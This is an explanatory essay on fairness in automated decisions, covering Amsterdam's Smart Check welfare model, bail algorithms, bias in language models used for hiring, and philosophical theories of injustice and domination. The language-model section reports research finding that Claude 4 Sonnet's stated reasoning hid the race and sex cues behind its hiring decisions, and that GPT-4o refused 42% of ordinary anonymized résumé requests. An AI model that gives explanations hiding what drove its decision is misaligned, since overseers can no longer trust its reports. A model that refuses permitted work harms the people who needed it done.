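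Different thresholds can also close a gap without helping anyone. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. In group A, 200 people have a 60% chance of an error in their application, and in group B, 100 people do. Another 80 people in each group have a 50% chance, and everybody else's chance is close to zero. If the city investigates everyone above 55%, it will wrongly investigate 80 people in group A and 40 in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 45% would make the numbers equal, but only by wrongly investigating 40 more people in group B, and nobody in group A would be better off. The city could instead equalize the numbers at 40 by investigating a random half of the 200 people in group A, but it would then miss 60 real errors.

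### Smart Check

Amsterdam used reweighting on a real system and let outsiders examine the results. A caseworker there checks every application for welfare benefits and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city official in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

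Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model and its code. The city couldn't legally share applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use sex, nationality, age or postcode. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how each feature affected a score. Anyone who scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

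The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. First, the label was whether an application had been "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. Second, more than 50% of the training cases had that label, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

The city chose to measure fairness by the number of wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in each group, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The table compares the original model's results on this measure and three others.

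| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged (statistical parity) | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but worse for Dutch applicants on the fourth, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

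The disparity looks smaller on the city's measure than on the false positive rate. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in this test warranted investigation. Lowering the non-Dutch figure on the city's measure to 13.7% would have met the city's goal, but blameless non-Dutch applicants would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for blameless Dutch applicants. This is because the same share of each group would have been wrongly flagged, but a smaller share of the non-Dutch group was blameless.

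The city then tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reviewed the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Smart Check was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than those with it, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

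To correct this, the city reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality, in the same direction as in the example above. Afterwards, the share of people wrongly flagged was almost the same for the two groups, and also for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city did not try to correct other disparities. The gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not measured.

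A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had persuaded the city to drop age and some other features, but in March 2022 it called for the whole project to stop. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model with equal results for migrants overall could still be unfair to migrant women, or to those in particular postcodes.

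In 2023 the city ran a pilot of about three months on nearly 1,600 live applications. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check describes three human steps after a flag: one employee checked whether the case was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. In the pilot, the disparities reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

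In November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte. The register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still includes the city's claim that the model treated groups more equally than the city's existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### Why did the disparities reverse?

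The excess of flags is easier to explain. A model trained on data in which half the cases are positive will overestimate risk in a population where positive cases are rare. If only 7% of applicants warranted investigation, and the features were as informative as in training, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a risk of about 9%. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but doesn't think the overestimation explains why the disparities changed direction.

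The reweighting may have overcorrected. The city chose weights to offset the imbalance between nationalities in its old files. If the imbalance was smaller among people applying in 2023, the same weights would have pushed the model too far the other way. This could explain the reversal for nationality, but it would explain the reversal for sex only if sex and nationality were connected, for example if most of the migrants were men.

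The old files were also an unusual sample, because they covered only people someone had decided to investigate. The city tested its caseworkers and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. If caseworkers had investigated those groups on weaker suspicions, a larger share of those investigations would have found nothing. A model could then learn to treat features common among women and Dutch people as signs of a correct application. That would fit the first model's bias against men and migrants, but it doesn't explain the pilot's results.

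Chance may also have played a part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women, a difference of 22%. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about one time in six. If it had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women instead, a gap at least that large would appear only about one time in 30. The counts of wrong flags are also uncertain because they depend on investigators' subjective judgments.

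The evidence doesn't show which of these mattered most. The team wanted about 12 more months to test and adjust the model. A longer pilot could have ruled out chance, but it would also have put more applicants through needless investigations.

### Does fixing one measure always worsen another?

Lighthouse Reports concludes from Smart Check that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another if the groups' true rates differ. This happened with the false discovery rate in Amsterdam, but the impossibility theorems don't establish it as a general rule. They show only that certain combinations of measures can't all be exactly equal across groups.

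The original model's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had ignored a random fifth of its flags on non-Dutch applicants.

| Gap between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants, percentage points | Original model | After ignoring a fifth of non-Dutch flags |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 7.9 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.2 |
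| False negative rate | 14.8 | 3.0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Four gaps would have shrunk and the fifth would have stayed the same, because discarding flags at random doesn't change the share of them that are wrong. But the city would have missed about 71 more applications that needed investigation for every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and it would have treated people differently by nationality.

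### The people a system replaces

When Amsterdam abandoned its Smart Check model, it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city knew about this bias only because it had needed something to compare the model with. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told journalists that returning to caseworkers was also a decision, though it didn't look like one. The city has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

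Pulitzer Center and Lighthouse Reports disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. If caseworkers didn't, the city could compare the model only with their earlier decisions about other people, and differences between the applicants could explain some of the result.

In many systems, the software advises a person who can overrule it. The best evidence on how such advice affects disparities comes from bail decisions in Kentucky. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an algorithm there gave defendants points based on 12 facts, with seven points for a new charge while another case was pending, for example. Judges learned whether the total meant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. Before then, about 90% of cases were in those categories,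 but judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used high-risk cases, which received no recommendation, to estimate what would have happened without the law. The recommendation increased release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had treated Black and white defendants with the same score similarly. Under the law, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the gap would still have been 3.3 points, because more Black defendants had high scores.

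Most of the disparity came from differences between judges rather than from individual judges ignoring the recommendation when the defendant was Black. About three-quarters of it disappeared when Albright allowed each judge to have a different overall response to the law. Judges who saw many Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for everyone. For every 10 points by which the Black share of a judge's defendants was higher, the judge's response was about 4 points weaker. Training judges to treat their own defendants alike regardless of race would therefore have left most of the disparity in place.

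Albright thinks the recommendation made judges more lenient because the legislature would share the blame if someone they released was arrested again. Judges in more racially mixed counties may have expected less protection from blame, though differences in judges' experience or local politics could also explain the pattern. In a 2025 revision, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off, down from 50% in the earlier version. The revised abstract no longer mentions race.

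Overruling an algorithm could still be worthwhile if judges have information it lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when overruling it. One reason may be that judges give too much weight to the current charge and too little to a defendant's record, as *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues. It reports an estimate that following an algorithm's recommendations could cut the number of people in jail by 42% without increasing missed court dates. But *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. A court could try to learn what those judges notice before restricting every judge's discretion.

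Better predictions on average don't guarantee smaller racial disparities. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) estimated how often Virginia's risk tool and judges misclassified defendants, using a method that allows for not knowing what detained defendants would have done if released. The tool misclassified Black defendants more often than white defendants, and the disparity in judges' decisions was larger. Replacing the tool with unaided judges might therefore have made the disparity worse.

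Courts usually give a tool's recommendations to a judge who makes the final decision, and the results can differ from both the tool's recommendations and what judges decided without it. The American Constitution Society (2018) found that risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia recommended much less incarceration but hardly changed incarceration levels, because judges varied so widely in whether they followed the advice. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites evidence that Virginia judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, although it notes that in other settings human discretion can correct an algorithm's bias. To find out whether a tool has reduced discrimination, a court therefore has to compare its final decisions before and after adopting the tool, not just the tool's scores with judges' earlier decisions.

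### Instructing a language model and editing it

An employer that rents a language model can't reweight its training data, but it can tell the model not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The instructions nearly eliminated racial and gender gaps in simple tests. But when the prompt included realistic details about the employer, gaps of up to 12 points appeared even with the instructions still in place.

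The failures were hard to predict. When the prompt included a description of Meta's company culture, three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. Asking them to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting Meta's statements about diversity, which the researchers suspected were responsible, made little difference.

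Reading the models' reasoning didn't help detect the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or sex changed, but neither appeared in its explanations.

Karvonen and Marks then tried changing the models from the inside. As a language model processes a text, it represents each word at each stage as a long list of numbers, or vector. The researchers averaged these vectors over texts about white people and over texts about Black people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u along which the model represents race. If v is the vector for a word in a résumé and b is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, the edited vector is

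v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

Suppose the white average lies at 6 along this direction and the Black average at 2. Words at 5.5 and 2.5 would both move to the midpoint, 4, while everything unrelated to that direction would stay the same. The researchers did this for race and sex together, at every word and every stage.

They tested the edit on four models whose internal workings are public. It reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all of them. They had found the directions using short invented texts, but the edit also worked on real résumés. It worked, too, when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college. On a standard test of general knowledge, the edit lowered Mistral Small's score by 0.1 points and the smaller Gemma 3 model's by 3.7. A cruder edit, which set every value along those directions to zero instead of the midpoint,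 left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Employers that use a closed model have to rely on its developer to make such a change.

Later work supports the doubts about instructions. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, under 12 pairs of male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale than those with male names. An instruction to disregard the candidate's name and sex reduced the gap to 0.14, not a significant change, although a different wording might have worked better.

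Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the effect, but it was bound to, because the male and female versions of each résumé were then identical. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name. Real résumés contain other clues to a candidate's sex and ethnicity. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested whether models could infer them from anonymized résumés that mentioned hobbies, volunteering and languages, and Hoffstedde and colleagues cite it as evidence that such details can bring bias back.

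A model that makes equal decisions may still contain information that could make them unequal. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. Approval rates were equal, but the internal difference between the two versions grew as the models processed the text. When the researchers magnified this difference by up to 40 times and added it back at certain stages, they could reverse nearly all decisions of some kinds. Because they magnified it so much, the experiment doesn't show that the models would discriminate in ordinary use, but it suggests that a later change to the model could undo the equal treatment. A bank should therefore repeat its audit after each update.

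Repairs can also have side effects, as they did for parents in Amsterdam. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four methods to ten fairly small models, each time targeting stereotypes about either race, religion, gender or profession. When the targeted stereotypes weakened, stereotypes of another kind often grew stronger, or the model's preference for sentences that made sense weakened. The test measured which sentences a model rated as more probable, so it doesn't show how repairs would affect hiring decisions. None of these experiments on language models tested a way to correct the preference for younger candidates that Bone and colleagues found.

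## What does equality demand when the past was unjust?

Suppose a mortgage lender's model predicts defaults correctly and has no information about race. Of 1,000 Black applicants, 600 have low savings, and of 1,000 white applicants, 300 do. In both groups, 30% of those with low savings would default, compared with 10% of everyone else. The lender loses $40,000 on a default and earns $10,000 when a borrower repays, so it refuses anyone whose risk is above 20%. It therefore turns away 60% of the Black applicants and 30% of the white ones. Suppose also that the two groups would have had the same savings if nobody had discriminated against Black people in jobs and housing. Then that discrimination caused 300 of the 600 refusals of Black applicants.

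The people who discriminated against those 300 applicants, or against their parents, wronged them. It is less clear that the lender wrongs the applicants too. It bears them no ill will, and some philosophers think discrimination is wrong because of the decision maker's hostility or disrespect. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, points out that on such accounts an algorithm's decisions would seldom count as wrongful discrimination, unless its designers were prejudiced or careless. The decisions might still be wrong for some other reason.

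Hellman (2020) argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that greater accuracy does not solve the problem when records correctly show the effects of past injustice. Accurate predictions give the lender a good answer to applicants who say they were misjudged, but refused applicants can accept every number in its files and still object to how it uses them.

### Adding to an earlier wrong

Hellman thinks the lender has a moral reason not to refuse these applicants. On this account, someone compounds an injustice if they worsen the harm of an earlier wrong and do so because of that wrong or its immediate effects. In Hellman's clearest example, an insurer charges Amy more for life insurance because her partner has abused her, which makes her more likely to die within the year. The higher premium adds to the harm the abuse has already done her.

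Few lenders use a wrong as directly as that. In Hellman's lending example, Darnell earns less than he should because employers passed him over when they saw his Black-sounding name. A lender notices that judging people by income excludes many Black applicants, so it searches a large dataset for other predictors and settles on credit history, health and marital status. But low pay can lead to a poor credit history, the stress of discrimination damages people's health, and badly paid men are less likely to marry. The new model may therefore carry the same injustice forward.

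The principle gives the lender a reason but not an absolute duty, and the lender also has a good reason to avoid defaults. Hellman accepts that someone may leave an abusive partner even if the partner's behaviour stems from abuse he suffered himself. In hiring and lending, the principle might change the result only for people who fall just short, such as an applicant with a 21% risk.

The lender also does not need proof about each applicant. Hellman thinks the strength of the reason depends partly on the probability that injustice explains the person's position. In the example above, that probability is 50% for a Black applicant with low savings, because half of these applicants would have had low savings anyway.

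### Inequality that follows social lines

In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) objects to the consequences of the lender's decisions, regardless of what made the applicants poor. Inequality does extra damage when it follows lines that people notice and care about, such as race or sex. Eidelson calls this patterned inequality and describes several ways it sustains itself.

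If Black applicants have had worse schooling on average, an employer may treat race as a clue to skill. Black students who expect this have less reason to invest in their skills, so race becomes a more reliable clue. Where people live and socialize mostly within their own race, one person's setback also deprives friends and relatives of a contact who might have helped them find work. When a group is stigmatized, the rest of society tends to accept its hardships as normal or blame the group for them. As an example, Eidelson notes that the United States responded more harshly to crack cocaine in Black communities than to opioids in white ones.

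All of this would hold even if the predictions were perfect. Eidelson imagines a decision maker who knows everything and always picks the people who will perform best. In an unequal society, the people picked would still come disproportionately from the groups that had the best opportunities. Real predictions make this worse because, as David Gray Grant also argues, members of disadvantaged groups who would succeed have more trouble showing it.

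History matters less to Eidelson than to Hellman. Eidelson thinks the case for breaking up the racial pattern would be just as strong if the pattern had come about innocently. The harm also extends well beyond the people the lender refuses, to everyone whose prospects the pattern affects. On this argument, the refused applicants need not have been personally wronged. They have a claim to help because helping them would improve the pattern.

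### When the two principles give different advice

A minimum height for prison guards excludes more women than men. Hellman accepts that this rule doesn't compound an injustice, since women aren't shorter because anyone wronged them. But it keeps women out of a traditionally male job, so Eidelson's argument counts against it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a less familiar example from online advertising, a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of an advertisement for careers in science and technology. The advertiser wanted a neutral audience, but the platform showed the advertisement to more men than women. The researchers suggested that other advertisers had outbid it for women's attention because women are more valuable as customers. If so, it is hard to identify an earlier wrong whose effects the platform counted against anyone, but the pattern of men in technical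 jobs and women outside them would still persist.

The principles can also conflict in the case of the mortgage lender. Eidelson considers a bank that relaxes its criteria to help Black applicants, many of whom then default and end up worse off than if they had never borrowed. If this sets back efforts to reduce patterned inequality on balance, Eidelson's argument supports the stricter criteria. Hellman might agree, since refusing someone a harmful loan doesn't make an earlier injury worse.

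But suppose the lender approves 300 more Black applicants with low savings, and the loans are a good bet for the borrowers. The 210 who repay gain $30,000 each and the 90 who default lose $60,000 each, for a net gain of $900,000. Each foreclosure also lowers the combined value of nearby homes by $15,000, or $1.35 million for all 90. If the neighbours are Black too, Black families as a whole lose $450,000. Eidelson's argument then favours refusing the loans, at least if money is the only effect. Hellman's principle still gives the lender a reason to approve each applicant whose poverty comes from injustice, because refusal denies that person a good bet.

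Eidelson thinks Hellman's principle draws its appeal from cases in which someone makes use of a wrong. An insurer that raises Amy's premium treats abuse as just another piece of data, which can suggest that it finds the abuse acceptable. But suppose a prison refuses early release to people whose personality tests show a tendency to violence, and one prisoner would have passed if his parents had not abused him. The prison would use the same test in a world without child abuse, so Eidelson sees no sense in which it accepts or exploits what the prisoner's parents did. The prison owes him what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous.

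The same could be said of the mortgage lender, which would care about savings even in a perfectly just society. Hellman answers that employers and lenders choose their criteria knowing how unequal people's opportunities have been, and so bear some responsibility for the effects. In a reply to Eidelson, she also suggests that the two of them may simply have different intuitions.

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, argues that a different duty explains these intuitions better: not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off. Suppose injustice has left Darnell worse off, and an airline refuses to train him as a pilot because he is colour-blind. His colour-blindness has nothing to do with past discrimination, so the airline doesn't compound an injustice. But it does disadvantage him further, and on Lippert-Rasmussen's account that counts as much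 as if it had rejected him for something discrimination had caused.

A lender would also find this duty easier to apply, because it would not have to trace the cause of each feature in its model. Hellman's principle may apply to fewer models than it seems to. *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* argues that using algorithms rarely breaches some versions of the principle. For example, if the principle forbade only treating the wrong itself as a reason, a model that used savings would comply.

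A lender could consistently accept all three principles. Eidelson's best explains why a society should worry about the gap between 60% and 30%. It is much less helpful to Darnell, who wants to know what the lender owes him, not how lending to him would improve a pattern. We can answer his question with Lippert-Rasmussen's duty, which doesn't require the lender to have exploited anything.

### What can one lender do?

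The lender might object that it didn't cause the gap in savings and can't close it. Each of the 300 extra loans has a 30% risk of default, so the lender expects to lose $5,000 per loan, or $1.5 million in total. If it recovered the money from the 1,100 people it already lends to, each would pay about $1,360 more, including the 400 who are Black.

Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, of whom 50 have suffered abuse and will cost it $400 each in claims this year, while the others will cost $200 each. If it charges everyone the same price, it needs $210 from each customer. A rival that asks about abuse can offer the other 950 a price of $200. If they all leave, the first insurer will have to charge the remaining 50 customers $400, so its single price will not have helped them.

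Hellman therefore suggests that the right response may be a law forbidding all insurers to charge abuse victims more. No insurer would then be at a disadvantage, and $10 from each customer would cover the cost. Hellman cites an article in which Emily Wilson counted 42 US states that ban at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence. A government could also pay lenders the expected $5,000 loss on each loan, so that taxpayers rather than other borrowers would bear the cost.

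The philosopher Iris Marion Young offered another answer to the objection that the lender is not to blame. Young called an injustice structural when many people and institutions, pursuing their own aims mostly within accepted rules, together put whole groups under threat of domination or deprivation. Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, applies Young's idea that everyone who takes part in such a process shares responsibility for changing it, whether or not they are at fault. How much each must do depends on their power, their privilege, their interest in change and their ability to act with others.

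On this view, a national bank must do more than a small credit union, and a small lender might meet its responsibility by supporting a law. The objection is a good one against demanding that one lender close the wealth gap, but it doesn't excuse a lender from looking for an equally accurate model that refuses fewer Black applicants, or from telling regulators what its current model does.

### Bad luck and equal standing

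All these arguments assume that some inequalities are unjust, and egalitarians disagree about which. Luck egalitarians accept inequalities that result from people's free choices and informed gambles, but not those that result from circumstances beyond their control. Binns uses this view to criticize COMPAS for considering the crime rates of a defendant's family, social circle or neighbourhood. On this view, using such features is objectionable if defendants didn't choose them, whether or not they correlate with race.

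Luck egalitarianism covers more cases than either Hellman's principle or Eidelson's. The table compares four applicants, each with low savings and a 30% risk of default, and shows whether each principle gives the lender a reason to favour approval.

| Applicant | Compounding injustice | Patterned inequality | Luck egalitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darnell, who is Black and whom employers passed over because of his race | Yes | Yes | Yes |
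| Tom, who is white and whose guardian stole his inheritance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grace, who is Black and lost her savings in a flood | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alan, who is white and gave up his job to care for his mother | No | No | No |

Hellman leaves open whether there is also a reason not to compound misfortunes such as Grace's.

The lender's data would show that four people had low savings, but probably not why. Binns sees this as a general problem, because what a person deserves often depends on circumstances and life experience that no training set contains. The lender could ask applicants to explain why their savings were low, but then it would have to judge whose poverty was excusable.

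Elizabeth Anderson considers that kind of judgement a reason to reject luck egalitarianism. As Green summarizes the dilemma, refusing to help disadvantaged people blames them for their misfortune, while helping them on the grounds that they are inferior expresses contempt. Anderson also objects that standard luck egalitarianism would leave people like Alan, who chose to look after someone else, to bear the resulting losses themselves.

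In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Anderson proposed relational equality instead, the ideal that people relate to one another as equals, with nobody ranked as superior or inferior. On this view, a distribution of money should be judged by whether it lets everyone live as an equal member of society. Nobody has to show that they are poor through no fault of their own, so Alan has the same claim as Darnell to whatever equal standing requires.

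To apply relational equality to the mortgage lender, we look at what happens to people after it refuses them. If buying a home is the only way to escape insecure tenancies and bad schools, then refusing 60% of Black applicants helps keep them in a lower rank. The same refusals would matter much less in a city where tenants had secure homes and every district had good schools. They would also matter less if the loans were for holiday homes.

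This ideal gives less precise guidance than luck egalitarianism. It can explain why the gap in refusals is a problem, but it can't determine whether the lender should approve 100 more Black applicants or 300. A luck egalitarian could also reply that unequal shares matter even between people who respect each other. If one of two neighbouring towns had bad soil and its residents died ten years earlier as a result, they would have a complaint even if nobody looked down on them. Anderson could answer that people who see each other as equals wouldn't leave the poorer town to manage alone, but then equal standing would depend partly on how resources are distributed.

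### Harm that isn't a smaller share

The wrong in demeaning search results is hard to explain as an unfair distribution. Safiya Noble found that searches for terms like "Black girls" returned mostly pornography. Latanya Sweeney found that a search was 25% more likely to bring up something about an arrest record if the first name sounded Black than if it sounded white. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses both as possible cases of representational harm.

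Some of the damage is distributive. An employer who searches an applicant's name and sees an arrest-record result may hire someone else. But a Black girl who sees the pornographic results has a complaint even if she never loses a job or a loan because of them.

A distributive theorist could say that respect is also a good, and that Black girls get too little of it in the search results. John Rawls, a distributive theorist, counted the social bases of self-respect among the goods a just society must distribute fairly. But if the aim were equal shares, the company could achieve it by returning pornography for "white girls" too, which would demean more people. A distributive theorist can avoid this by requiring a decent minimum of respect for everyone, but that minimum would have to rule out treating people as inferiors, which is already a standard for how people relate to each other.

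As with the lender, accuracy is not an adequate defense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some scholars consider these search results unfair even if a higher percentage of Black women than of other women work in pornography. Relational equality explains why, since a statistic about an industry does not justify presenting a whole group of girls as sexual objects to anyone who looks them up.

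Philosophers dispute whether recognition and distribution are separate. Binns gives the example of a country with several official languages, which may have a duty to represent each equally even if no individual speaker can show a loss. Others think every dispute about money is also a dispute about whose traits and work society values.

### Can these ideals guide the design of a model?

Kasirzadeh argues that a loan can satisfy a fairness measure and still do little for justice. In an invented example, a technology company drives up housing costs in the city where Mandy, a low-paid mother of two, rents her home. Her landlord evicts her. The company responds to public anger with a loan algorithm that meets a standard of equal opportunity, and Mandy receives the maximum loan. She will probably fall into debt, because the company hasn't changed the conditions that made her need the money. The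 example assumes the loan turns out badly, though a cheap enough loan might have kept her housed. But it shows that comparing approval rates isn't enough to tell whether borrowers are better off.

Green uses the term "formal algorithmic fairness" for studying each decision in isolation. "Substantive algorithmic fairness" also covers the social hierarchies that produce differences between groups and the harm that follows an unfavourable decision. Green points out that even a perfect prediction of reoffending would lead courts to detain a larger share of Black defendants if past and present discrimination had left more of them in circumstances that lead to crime. Such a prediction would pass the usual tests of error rates and predictive value while preserving the inequality.

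For mortgages, Green's approach would mean reducing the gap in savings and making it less harmful not to get a loan, perhaps by giving tenants more security. For university admissions, Green similarly suggests funding schools more equally and creating more ways to live well without a degree. Both would make disputes over the admissions formula less important, but an admissions office can't do either by itself.

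In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe observe that common definitions of fairness take the decision maker's goal as given. If a lender's goal is profit, the people who "merit" a loan are those it expects to profit from, and the lender counts as fair if it treats equally profitable people alike. Kasy and Abebe propose also measuring how an algorithm changes inequality in people's lives and asking who has the power to choose its goal.

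The mortgage example shows that a lender can be fair to equally profitable people and still increase racial inequality. If the lender knew nothing about savings, it would estimate everyone's risk at the overall average of 19% and lend to all 2,000 applicants. When it learns about savings, a 30-point racial gap in refusals appears. If it could then predict every default perfectly, it would refuse 22% of Black applicants and 16% of white ones, and the gap would shrink to 6 points. In all three cases, it treats applicants alike if they seem equally profitable, but the effect on racial inequality is very different. More accurate predictions can therefore increase or reduce inequality, and we have to look at the effects on applicants to know which.

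A developer could object that most of this helps decide whether to use a model, not how to build one. Secure tenancies and better schools are policies, not software settings. Green declines to turn substantive equality into a mathematical model, arguing that this would repeat the narrow approach substantive equality is meant to replace.

The best reply is that developers already build a view about what matters into a model when they choose its goal, its label and its threshold. The lender's threshold of 20% comes entirely from its own profits and losses. Suppose that approving an applicant also has a social value of b dollars that those figures leave out. The lender should then approve anyone whose risk p satisfies

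p < (10,000 + b)/50,000

When b is zero, the threshold is 20%. Once b exceeds $5,000, the threshold rises above 30%, and the lender approves people with low savings. The predictions stay equally accurate, which fits Eidelson's observation that a decision maker who cares about a group's make-up should change how it uses a prediction rather than the prediction itself.

The principles differ over who should receive this extra weight. Under Hellman's principle, it should go to people whose poverty probably comes from injustice. Under luck egalitarianism, it should go to anyone who is poor through no fault of their own, and under Eidelson's principle, to anyone whose loan would weaken the racial pattern. If the lender gave the extra weight to everyone with low savings, it would close the gap entirely without needing data on race. But the lender would make 900 extra loans instead of 300, at an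 expected cost of $4.5 million instead of $1.5 million.

Hellman also gives developers a task that fits their ordinary practice, which is to have the training procedure look for features that predict repayment equally well but exclude fewer people from disadvantaged groups. If it finds some, the lender can avoid part of the injustice with little loss of accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the developers learn how much of it depended on the effects of past wrongs.

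This reply shows that the ideals can affect a model's design, but none of them gives the value of b. To estimate b, someone would have to follow borrowers and their neighbours for years after the loans and compare them with similar people whom lenders refused. Even a good estimate would not settle whether the lender, its other customers or the public should pay. If the real remedy was to lower Mandy's rent, no value of b would help her.

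## When does automated decision-making amount to domination?

Suppose the mortgage lender becomes generous. It gives extra weight to applicants with low savings, and the racial gap in refusals closes. The applicants are better off, but they had no say in the new policy, and the lender could drop it next month without giving a reason. Philosophers in the republican tradition think something is wrong with the applicants' position even if the lender never changes its mind. They call it domination, which means subjection to power that those under it cannot control, whether or not anyone uses the power. ("Republican" refers here to an idea of liberty that goes back to ancient Rome, not to a modern party.)

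### The kindly master

The usual illustration of domination is a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. If freedom is what Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, people are unfree only to the extent that others obstruct them, so this slave seems free. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks he isn't, because the master could start giving orders at any moment. Hamilton (2025) explains in *Digital Domination* that the slave will probably also adjust what he does to suit the master, who therefore controls him without interfering. Someone who flatters a bad-tempered spouse to keep the peace is in a similar position.

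On Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices that the other is in a position to make. People who apply this to algorithms usually look for three conditions: one party depends on the other, the other has more power, and the dependent party has no effective control over how the other uses that power. A master restrained only by his conscience still meets the third condition, because the slave can't make him follow it.

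Someone can also interfere with a person without dominating them. When an alcoholic asks a friend to lock up the drinks, the friend limits his options but does so on his instructions.

Domination comes in degrees. Ruth is more exposed to her bank's power if it is the only bank in town, and if she needs the van to earn a living rather than for holidays. She is less exposed if the bank has to name someone accountable for every refusal.

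Iris Marion Young's account of domination focuses on institutions rather than masters. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) summarizes her view that a just society supports people in developing and using their abilities, which oppression prevents. It also supports them in taking part in deciding their actions and the conditions under which they act, which domination prevents.

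The two accounts can disagree about a case like this one. Suppose every bank buys its credit scores from one company, which follows an industry standard that reflects what investors will pay for loans. Nobody in this chain can refuse Ruth at will, so it is hard to say who her master is. But she has no part in making the rules that decide whether she can buy a van, which Young counts as domination. Most people, though, have no part in making most of the rules they live under, so Young's account needs a way to pick out the serious cases.

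### Who holds the power?

Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms can't dominate anyone because they have no will of their own. If an automated decision dominates someone, the power probably belongs to whoever controls the software, just as a prisoner is in the power of whoever has the key.

Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, attributes the power to the people who develop and deploy a system. It helps to separate three groups. Developers include the managers who set a model's goal and decide how many errors are acceptable, as well as the programmers. Users are organisations that put the model to work, such as Ruth's bank. End-users are the people it scores. (The last term is misleading, since Ruth doesn't use the model; the bank uses it on her.)

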